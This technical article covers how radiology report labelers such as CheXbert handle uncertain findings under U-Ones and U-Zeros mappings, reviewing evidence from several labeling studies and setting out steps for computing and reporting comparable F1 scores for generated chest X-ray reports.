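*Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labelers' output with the image labels for the same 500 test studies, using the eight observations that were positive on at least 10% of the X-rays. The table shows the F1 for CheXbert under both mappings and for VisualCheXbert, a labeler that gives only positive and negative labels. The last column shows the F1 for marking every X-ray positive, calculated from the number of positives.

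| Observation | Positive X-rays | CheXbert, U-Zeros | CheXbert, U-Ones | VisualCheXbert | Always positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 153 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Edema | 78 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Pleural Effusion | 104 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 253 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Lung Opacity | 264 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
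| Support Devices | 261 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| No Finding | 62 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Average, weighted by positives | – | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

U-Ones scores at least as high as U-Zeros on every observation. The CheXpert labeler's results are nearly the same, with weighted averages of 0.50 and 0.55. For atelectasis, CheXbert's confidence intervals under the two mappings don't overlap (0.22–0.38 for U-Zeros and 0.44–0.57 for U-Ones).

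But F1 is a poor way to compare the mappings here. For Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, CheXbert's F1 under U-Zeros is only 0.12, so labeling more cases positive raises it if more than 6% of those added labels are correct. The score nearly doubles under U-Ones, although the radiologist's labels for the same reports suggest that uncertain cases were no more likely to have the condition than negative or blank ones.

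Jain and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each labeler's output, and the classifiers' AUROC gave the opposite result. Averaged over the eight observations, U-Zeros scored 0.84 with either labeler, while U-Ones scored 0.81 with CheXbert's labels and 0.79 with the CheXpert labeler's. For Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, switching from U-Zeros to U-Ones lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.55 with CheXbert's labels and from 0.69 to 0.30, far below chance, with the CheXpert labeler's. U-Ones again helped with atelectasis, raising AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77 with CheXbert's labels and from 0.70 to 0.75 with the CheXpert labeler's.

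### Predicting the image label from the report

VisualCheXbert avoids a fixed mapping by learning to predict the image labels from the report. Its developers built it in three steps:

1. They trained an image classifier on CheXpert and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, which gave a probability for each of the 14 observations.
2. They trained a BERT model to predict these probabilities from the impression of the matching report.
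3. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that turns the 14 predictions into a positive or negative label for each observation.

VisualCheXbert's weighted F1 of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.71–0.75) was well above the next best labeler's 0.55 (0.53–0.58). But marking every X-ray positive for all eight observations would have scored 0.56, so 0.55 is a weak baseline. VisualCheXbert also had an advantage over the other labelers because its developers fitted the logistic regression on the test studies themselves, leaving out one study at a time, so it could learn how common each observation was in them.

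Logistic regression on the existing labeler's output can provide most of the improvement without a new language model. Choosing the better of U-Zeros and U-Ones for each observation gave the CheXpert labeler a weighted F1 of 0.56. A logistic regression on its labels for all 14 observations raised this to 0.70. Such a model can use the label for one observation as evidence about another. When the developers fitted a similar model to the radiologist's report labels, a positive label for Cardiomegaly multiplied the odds of Enlarged Cardiomediastinum by 9.6. Uncertain labels for atelectasis and edema multiplied the odds of Lung Opacity by 2.9 and 7.9, which makes sense if the radiologist could see an opacity and was unsure only of its cause.

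VisualCheXbert also improved most on observations that reports tend to leave out, such as an enlarged heart. It did no better than CheXbert with U-Ones on pleural effusion and barely better on edema.

These results make VisualCheXbert a candidate for labeling training images, but not an obvious choice for scoring generated reports. It can mark a finding positive because the rest of the text makes it likely, so a generated report could get credit for a finding it never mentions.

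### Cases labeled from both the image and the report in 2026

In a 2026 study by Fytas and colleagues, two consultant radiologists labeled 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without patient history and, separately, labeled the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The table gives the kappa between the two readers for the images and for the reports, with partial credit when one reader chose "uncertain" and the other a definite answer. The last two columns compare the image labels with one reader's report labels, counting every uncertain label first as a disagreement and then as an agreement.

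| Observation | Two image readers | Two report readers | Image and report, worst case | Image and report, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Lung Opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Even with the best possible mapping, the agreement on consolidation is only 0.27, so most of the disagreement must come from definite labels. Of 148 reports positive for consolidation, 93 had an X-ray that was not. One likely reason is that radiologists often need the patient's history to distinguish consolidation from other kinds of opacity, and only the radiologist who wrote the report had that history.

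The lack of history also made the image readers less certain. Across 12 abnormalities, the final image labels included 248 uncertain ones, compared with 80 in the report labels. An image reader's negative label therefore doesn't prove that a radiologist with more information was wrong to suspect the finding.

Fytas and colleagues did not compare U-Ones with U-Zeros, and they left uncertain labels out when they tested image classifiers. Their results still show that a classifier's rank can depend on whether the labels come from reports or images. The classifier that ranked first for atelectasis against report labels ranked ninth against image labels.

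*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. Radiologists reviewed the images and reports of 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies and identified cardiomegaly in 1,080. The dataset's labels were positive in only 14 of these, even with uncertain counted as positive. Of the 1,066 missed cases, the report ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 and didn't mention one in the other 1,011. Counting uncertain as negative instead (U-Zeros) could not have recovered any of them, since it only removes positives.

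The sample consists mostly of reports that the labelers considered normal. MIMIC-CXR's label was No Finding for 1,998 of the 2,160 studies, a far higher share than in the dataset as a whole, so the 14 cases don't mean that the dataset's labels miss 99% of enlarged hearts in general.

In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), separate groups of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-rays and their reports. Measured against the image labels, the report labels had an F1 of 0.17 for cardiomegaly and 0.45 for consolidation. When the heart was borderline, the radiologist writing the report might mention it with a caveat, while the one labeling the image tended to ignore it. U-Ones would count that caveat as a positive, which would be a false positive against the image label.

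### Uncertainty in the image labels

The image labels are least certain for some of the findings that radiologists hedge most. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) breaks down the votes of the five radiologists who labeled CheXpert's test images. For atelectasis, all five agreed that it was present on 32 X-rays and absent on 200. On the other 268, more than half of the test set, at least one disagreed with the majority. Saying that the X-ray "confirmed" possible atelectasis therefore often means that three or four of the five radiologists thought it was there.

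Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays, with at least two readers for each image. Agreement beyond chance was 0.60 for Lung Lesion, 0.44 for Lung Opacity and 0.23 for Pleural Other. Pleural Other combines thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, which readers tend to describe separately.

A hedge also doesn't correspond to a single probability. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) points out that experts disagree about what individual phrases mean, and that the meaning also depends on context. "Probably pneumonia given patient history" doesn't express quite the same certainty as "probably pneumonia".

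In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) therefore represent each phrase as a distribution of probabilities, based on a survey of radiologists. When the true label is unknown, they replace it with the probability that the phrase means "more likely than not". If the distribution for "maybe" were centered on 50%, this value would be 0.5, halfway between the 0 of U-Zeros and the 1 of U-Ones. "Likely" would get a higher value, but labelers lose this difference when they mark both phrases as uncertain.

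### Radiologists' judgments of generated reports

The studies so far concern reports written by radiologists. Kontogeorgis and colleagues asked whether a radiologist who can see the X-ray finds a generated report with a higher score more acceptable.

Their two radiologists rated each of the 970 generated reports in 12 categories, such as pneumothorax and heart silhouette. They decided whether each category was clinically relevant and whether the report was correct, incorrect or silent about it. A report counted as acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category, and 39.4% were.

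CheXbert F1 showed no positive association with these judgments. Its rank correlation was −0.126, with a confidence interval that included zero. RadGraph F1 had a correlation of 0.372 (0.180–0.540). Both metrics compare generated reports with the same reference reports, so the difference suggests that flawed references don't fully explain CheXbert's weak result. RadGraph F1 retains more of the report's content than a list of 14 labels does.

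CheXbert F1 also gives every error the same weight. It penalizes a missed pneumothorax no more than a trivial finding the system invented, whereas the radiologists could treat the invented finding as irrelevant.

In this study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues counted uncertain labels as not positive throughout, so the result applies only to U-Zeros. The correlation with the radiologists' judgments could be higher, lower or the same under U-Ones. Someone could check this without new ratings by computing a second set of F1 scores for the same 970 reports. Even then, the sample would not be random, because it includes only the studies the radiologists had time to finish.

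### Fidelity when only the wording changes

None of this evidence establishes which mapping better measures fidelity to the reference report. A good measure of fidelity should give the same score when two references differ in wording but not in meaning. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for several metrics, including CheXbert F1. They used a language model to rewrite reference reports in different styles, then scored nine report generators against the original and rewritten versions. Radiologists checked 480 pairs and found that 98.8% of the rewrites would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals.

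Many of the metrics were sensitive to style, sometimes enough to change the ranking of systems. For example, shortening the description of normal findings moved one system from third place to first on RadCliQ-v1, a score that combines several other metrics.

One of the rewriting styles changes the hedges while keeping the radiologist's confidence about the same, for example by replacing "consistent with" with "likely represents". If a labeler marks the first phrase positive and the second uncertain, U-Zeros changes the reference label from positive to negative, while U-Ones leaves it positive. U-Ones is therefore less sensitive to this rewording, but it would also leave the label positive if "pneumonia" were changed to "cannot exclude pneumonia", which has a different meaning.

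## Computing and reporting a score that others can compare

The evidence doesn't settle whether an uncertain label should count as positive or negative, so a paper should give F1 under both mappings, with enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) ask the makers of labeled X-ray datasets to document the labeling tool, its version, its rules and how it handles uncertainty, all of which also affect a clinical-efficacy score.

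### A study that keeps the two mappings apart

*Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, from July 2026, is a good model, even though it tests image and text classifiers and not report generators. It treats U-Ones, its primary endpoint, and U-Zeros as different targets, not as two estimates of one truth, and gives the number of positives under each, here for the 1,349 test studies:

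| Observation | Positive, U-Ones | Positive, U-Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 144 | 88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 133 | 99 |
| Edema | 45 | 20 |
| Pleural Effusion | 66 | 60 |
| Consolidation | 36 | 30 |

Four models that use the indication have a macro-F1 under both mappings, and the top-ranked model differs between the two. The paper's own model, SectionGuard-MI, ranks last under U-Ones, with 0.257 against 0.266 to 0.276 for the others, but first under U-Zeros, with 0.255 against 0.244 to 0.249. However, the gaps are small, the U-Zeros scores have no confidence intervals, and the models seem to have been trained separately for each target.

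The study is a weaker model for sharing, because its code is available only on request.

### 1. Fix the labeler and its version

The name "CheXbert" doesn't identify a specific labeler, because the public version differs from the one in the paper. According to the documentation by Smit and colleagues, the public version was trained on about 187,000 MIMIC-CXR reports with CheXpert labels and then on 1,000 that radiologists had labeled.

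RadEval's code downloads its copy of the labeler from Stanford AIMI's *RRG_scorers* (2022), where the file's history shows a single upload, numbered 4ccc069. The code requests the file by name only, so a later upload could replace it without notice. To detect a change, an evaluator can keep a hundred labeled reports and relabel them before each new evaluation. If any label differs, the labeler or its settings have changed.

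If the labeler is a language model, the prompt is part of its version. In the prompt that Kobayashi and colleagues used, 0 means either that a finding is absent or that the report doesn't mention it. The same model would produce different labels with a prompt that separates the two cases.

### 2. Label the same section on both sides

An evaluator who saves time by comparing the reference labels that come with MIMIC-CXR with CheXbert labels for generated findings is mixing both labelers and sections. The MIMIC-CXR labels come from rule-based labelers and mostly from the impression, which 82.4% of reports have, according to Johnson and colleagues. A No Finding count far higher than CheXbert gives for the reference findings is a sign of this mixing, as the two counts for MAIRA-1's test set suggest.

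The dataset also includes a file of labels from a radiologist. In that file, even No Finding can be uncertain, for example when a report says only "no change from previous", so that label needs a mapping too.

CheXbert ignores any text after the first 512 tokens of a report. Smit and colleagues tell users to disregard the error messages that long reports cause, and RadEval's code truncates the text without showing any. If the evaluator joins the findings and the impression, truncation removes the end of the impression first. When a reference report mentions a finding only there, CheXbert labels the finding blank, and a generated report that correctly asserts it gets a false positive. The evaluator should count tokens before labeling and report how many texts exceeded the limit.

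### 3. Save all four labels before mapping them

RadEval's scoring function saves only labels that it has already mapped. To save all four labels, the evaluator has to take the network's highest-scoring class for each observation directly. The numbers for these classes are not the codes in CheXbert's output files:

| Label | Output file | Class number in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 |
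| Negative | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertain | −1 | 3 |
| Blank | Empty | 0 |

Code that treats every class number above zero as positive would count "no pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax. An implausibly high number of pneumothoraces in the reference reports is a sign of this mistake.

### 4. Apply the same mapping to both sides

Suppose an evaluator loads saved reference labels made with U-Zeros but scores new reports with RadEval's default, U-Ones. System A, the hypothetical system with an F1 of 0.600 under U-Zeros and 0.673 under U-Ones, would then score 0.622, a plausible number that gives no sign of the mismatch.

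A simple test exposes the mistake: score the reference reports against themselves, using the saved labels for one side. F1 should be exactly 1. In System A's test set, with 200 positive and 100 uncertain references, the mixed mappings give

2 × 200 / (200 + 300) = 0.800

The test also detects saved labels from another labeler or report section, as long as at least one label differs. It can also detect labels in the wrong order, which is a risk with RadEval because its saved file has no study numbers. It can't detect an error that affects both sides equally, such as cutting off the same long report both times.

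### 5. Compute F1 under both mappings

Many evaluators accept a library's default without knowing what it is. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its CheXbert score as an F1 over the presence or absence of labels. This description omits that the code counts uncertain findings as present.

The F1 function itself can also give a wrong result. If a table of 14 observations still contains −1, scikit-learn stops with an error, because, as its guide *Multiclass and multilabel algorithms* warns, none of its metrics supports several columns with more than two classes each. An evaluator who gets around this by scoring one observation at a time may get a number instead of an error. These are the results for System A:

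| Labels | `average` setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U-Zeros | `binary` | 0.600 |
| U-Zeros | `macro` | 0.750 |
| U-Zeros | `micro` | 0.840 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | `binary` | Error |
| 1, 0 and −1 | `macro` | 0.559 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | `micro` | 0.770 |

Only the first is the F1 for the finding. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the function ignores the choice of positive class unless `average` is `binary`. For a single column, `macro` therefore averages the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", which is high because most findings are absent. If −1 is left in the column, "uncertain" becomes a third class in the average. For a table of 14 columns that contain only 0 and 1, `macro` instead averages the F1 over the observations. Calculating the F1 for one observation by hand, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), shows whether the setting is right.

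Scoring the references against themselves, as in step 4, also shows whether `zero_division` is still at its default of 0. With that default, if one of the 14 observations has no positive references, the average F1 is 13/14, or 0.929, instead of 1.

Since scikit-learn 1.3, users can exclude undefined scores from the average, but this can make systems incomparable. Suppose two systems each average 0.400 on 13 observations, and the 14th is absent from the reference reports. If one system never asserts the 14th finding, its F1 for that observation is undefined and its average stays at 0.400. If the other asserts it once, it gets an F1 of 0 for that observation and its average drops to 0.371. A better approach is to leave the observation out for every system and report the omission.

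### 6. Publish the counts for each observation

Readers can recalculate F1 scores under another mapping if they have the label counts behind them, but not from the scores alone. The reference and generated reports can each have one of four labels for an observation, so there are 16 counts for each observation except No Finding, which has 4, for a total of 212. These counts are enough to calculate macro-F1 and micro-F1 under any of the rules in this reference. Example-based F1 also requires the labels for each pair of reports. The counts contain no report text, so they are easier to share than the reports of a restricted dataset.

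The counts also separate types of error. Xu and colleagues had radiologists mark the errors in 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 studies. Across all reports, a higher CheXbert score was associated with slightly more clinically significant errors (rank correlation 0.074, 95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.137). But among reports on the same study, a higher score was associated with fewer significant omissions (−0.503, interval −0.626 to −0.366). The score is therefore better evidence about omissions than about errors in general, and readers should be able to see the number of omissions.

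### 7. Bootstrap over patients

A bootstrap needs a unit to draw at random, and the obvious choice is the single image or report. But several X-rays of one patient tend to resemble each other, so drawing them separately makes the test set seem more informative than it is. The July 2026 study drew patients instead:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement.
2. Include every study of each patient, as often as that patient was drawn.
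3. Recalculate the scores.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

To compare two systems, the study used the same draws for both and calculated an interval for the difference.

Grouping by patient matters more on MIMIC-CXR than in the July study, which had 1.2 test studies per patient. The MAIRA-1 test set of Hyland and colleagues has 2,461 images from 285 patients, or 8.6 each. For a simple average over equal groups of m cases, with a correlation of ρ within each group, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the correct confidence interval is about a third wider than one that treats cases as independent for 8.6 images per patient, but 1% wider for 1.2 studies. F1 isn't a simple average, so this is only a rough guide.

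Papers differ in what they resample and how many times. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which tests a labeler, resamples reports 1,000 times. *RadPhi-3* (2024), on a small language model for radiology, resamples 10 times because its test data is so large, but 10 results are too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval.

### 8. Rescore the baselines

Published scores for older systems may have been computed with a different mapping, so the evaluator should rescore those systems' reports with the same code used for the new system. RadEval includes generated reports from several well-known systems and tests of whether a difference between two systems is statistically significant.

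The reports being compared must also cover the same studies. Xu and colleagues report that MAIRA-2's F1 over five observations was 59.1 on the findings in MIMIC-CXR's test split but 4.1 on those in ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 79 US sites. Hyland and colleagues published the identifiers of their test images so that others could use the same images.

If a baseline's reports aren't available, its published score belongs in a separate part of the table, labeled with the mapping used for uncertain findings or with "mapping not stated".

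### What to print

Most of this fits into a few lines of a methods section. For example:

> We labeled the findings sections of the generated and reference reports with CheXbert (Stanford AIMI, RRG_scorers, upload 4ccc069) and counted blank labels as negative. We report macro-F1 and micro-F1 for positive findings over 14 observations twice, once counting uncertain labels in both sets of reports as negative (U-Zeros) and once counting them as positive (U-Ones). No report exceeded 512 tokens. Confidence intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of 285 patients. We scored all baselines on the same studies with the same code.

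Specifying "for positive findings" is useful because some papers average over labels instead. *ChestPheNoT* avoids confusion by naming its two scores "present-only micro-F1" and "status macro-F1", the second of which averages over present, absent and uncertain.

The results table can show the scores and the nine counts, with all 16 counts in a supplementary file. The first row shows System A's numbers. As before, each heading gives the reference label first.

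| Observation | PP | PU | PN | UP | UU | UN | NP | NU | NN | F1, U-Zeros (95% CI) | F1, U-Ones (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 120 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 50 | 15 | 635 | 0.600 (… to …) | 0.673 (… to …) |
| Next observation | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Macro-F1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | … | … |
| Micro-F1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | … | … |

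Hyland and colleagues mark their U-Ones scores with a plus sign, as in "Macro-F1-14+", but the sign is easy to lose when someone copies the number. It is safer to name the labeler and the mapping in the column heading, as Jain and colleagues do.

### How to read a paper that doesn't state its mapping

The first place to look is the code. MIMIC-CXR-JPG's data use agreement requires publications that use the data to release their code, so it should often be available. The relevant line changes the uncertain class, 3 or −1, to 1 or 0. If there is no code, the name and version of a package may be enough. For example, *RadPhi-3* specifies version 0.0.2 of its CheXbert package, which a reader can inspect.

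The mapping a paper states for one calculation may not apply to another. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* counts uncertain as positive when it tests its retrained labeler, but it may not have used the same mapping to score the generated reports.

The second method is to match the paper's positive counts. The reader labels the same reference reports, counts the positives under both mappings and checks which counts match the paper's. Observations that radiologists often hedge are the most useful. On the July 2026 test set, an edema count of 20 would suggest U-Zeros and a count of 45 would suggest U-Ones. The pleural effusion counts, 60 and 66, are too close to distinguish the mappings if anything else differs. Support Devices is a good control because it is almost never labeled uncertain. If its count doesn't match under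 either mapping, the reader has the wrong studies, section or labeler. Even a perfect match shows only how the paper mapped the reference reports, not how it mapped the generated ones.

Some papers don't make clear how their F1 scores treat uncertain findings. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of evaluation metrics, describes CheXbert's four categories and then a micro-F1 "across all condition-label pairs", calculated with public code and its default settings. That description could fit U-Zeros, U-Ones or a four-class score. Such a score should not be ranked with others unless the code or the counts show which one was used.
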